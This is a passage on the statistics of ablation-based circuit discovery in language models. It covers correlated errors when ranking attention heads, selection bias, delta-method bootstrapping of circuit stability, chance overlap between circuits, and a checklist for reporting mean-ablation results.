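Most circuit studies use ablation effects to rank components or to keep those above a threshold. A small error can change the ranking or selection even if each effect is accurate enough on its own. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.50 and 0.47, each measured with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normal, the measured order is wrong 24% of the time. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8 because the heads share their reference and evaluation inputs, the order is wrong about 6% of the time. Comparing two heads therefore requires the standard error of their difference on shared inputs, since their separate standard errors don't account for this correlation.

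In Asiaee's example from image classifiers, two ways of simplifying a network were tested on the same inputs, and their rates of disagreement with the original network differed by 0.033. The Hoeffding half-width for this difference was 0.067, too wide to determine which method had the lower rate, but the betting half-width of 0.016 was narrow enough.

Selecting the heads with the largest measured effects also exaggerates those effects. If none of the 144 heads had any effect and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.03, the largest measured effect would still be about 0.08. An interval that allows for 144 comparisons has to extend about 3.6 standard errors in each direction instead of 2. Asiaee recommends showing results both with and without such a correction. To measure the selected heads' effects without this exaggeration in mean ablation, an experimenter needs new reference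 inputs as well as new evaluation inputs, because error in a head's estimated mean may have led to its selection.

The stability of the selected set is a separate result and needs its own measurement. A two-way bootstrap of the whole selection would take 100 × 1,000 × 156 = 15.6 million ablated runs for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The delta method makes it much cheaper. For each component k, store the measured effect dⱼₖ on every evaluation input and the projection sᵢₖ of every reference activation on that component's average gradient. Each repetition then resamples the rows of the two tables and computes

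Δ̂*ₖ = (average of the resampled dⱼₖ) + (average of the resampled sᵢₖ) − (average of all sᵢₖ).

This requires no further model runs and preserves the correlations between components, but it ignores curvature, so it helps to check a few repetitions with real ablations. The share of repetitions that select a component shows how secure its place in the circuit is. A component near the threshold may be selected in about half the repetitions, and listing it as undecided is more accurate than counting it as part of the circuit.

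Wu and colleagues used a simpler design for circuit searches. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each, and measured the overlap between each of the six pairs of circuits. For mean ablation, each sample would also need its own reference inputs. The six overlaps are not independent because they come from only four circuits, so they give only a rough indication of how much the circuits agree.

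The overlap also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on the number of components. Two random selections of 50 out of 156 heads and MLP layers share about 16, for a Jaccard index of 0.19, while two random selections of 100 out of 32,491 edges share almost none. The tentative threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues propose is therefore harder to reach by chance for edges than for heads and MLP layers. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies between resamples, since circuits with different edges may perform equally well.

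### What to report

Asiaee provides a short checklist for interventions in general, which includes the input distribution, the intervention distribution and any correction for multiple comparisons. A paper that uses mean ablation should also give:

- the reference distribution, and whether the mean is pooled or separate for each position or template;
- the number of independent inputs behind each mean, including the smallest such number;
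- whether the reference and evaluation samples overlap, and how the analysis deals with any overlap;
- whether the effect refers to the stored vector, the procedure with its stated n, or the true mean;
- a standard error that includes reference noise, with the method and the unit of resampling;
- the effect at two or more reference sample sizes, or the half-sample correction;
- for a ranking or circuit, how often each component is selected when both samples change;
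- the estimated means themselves, so that others can repeat the same intervention.
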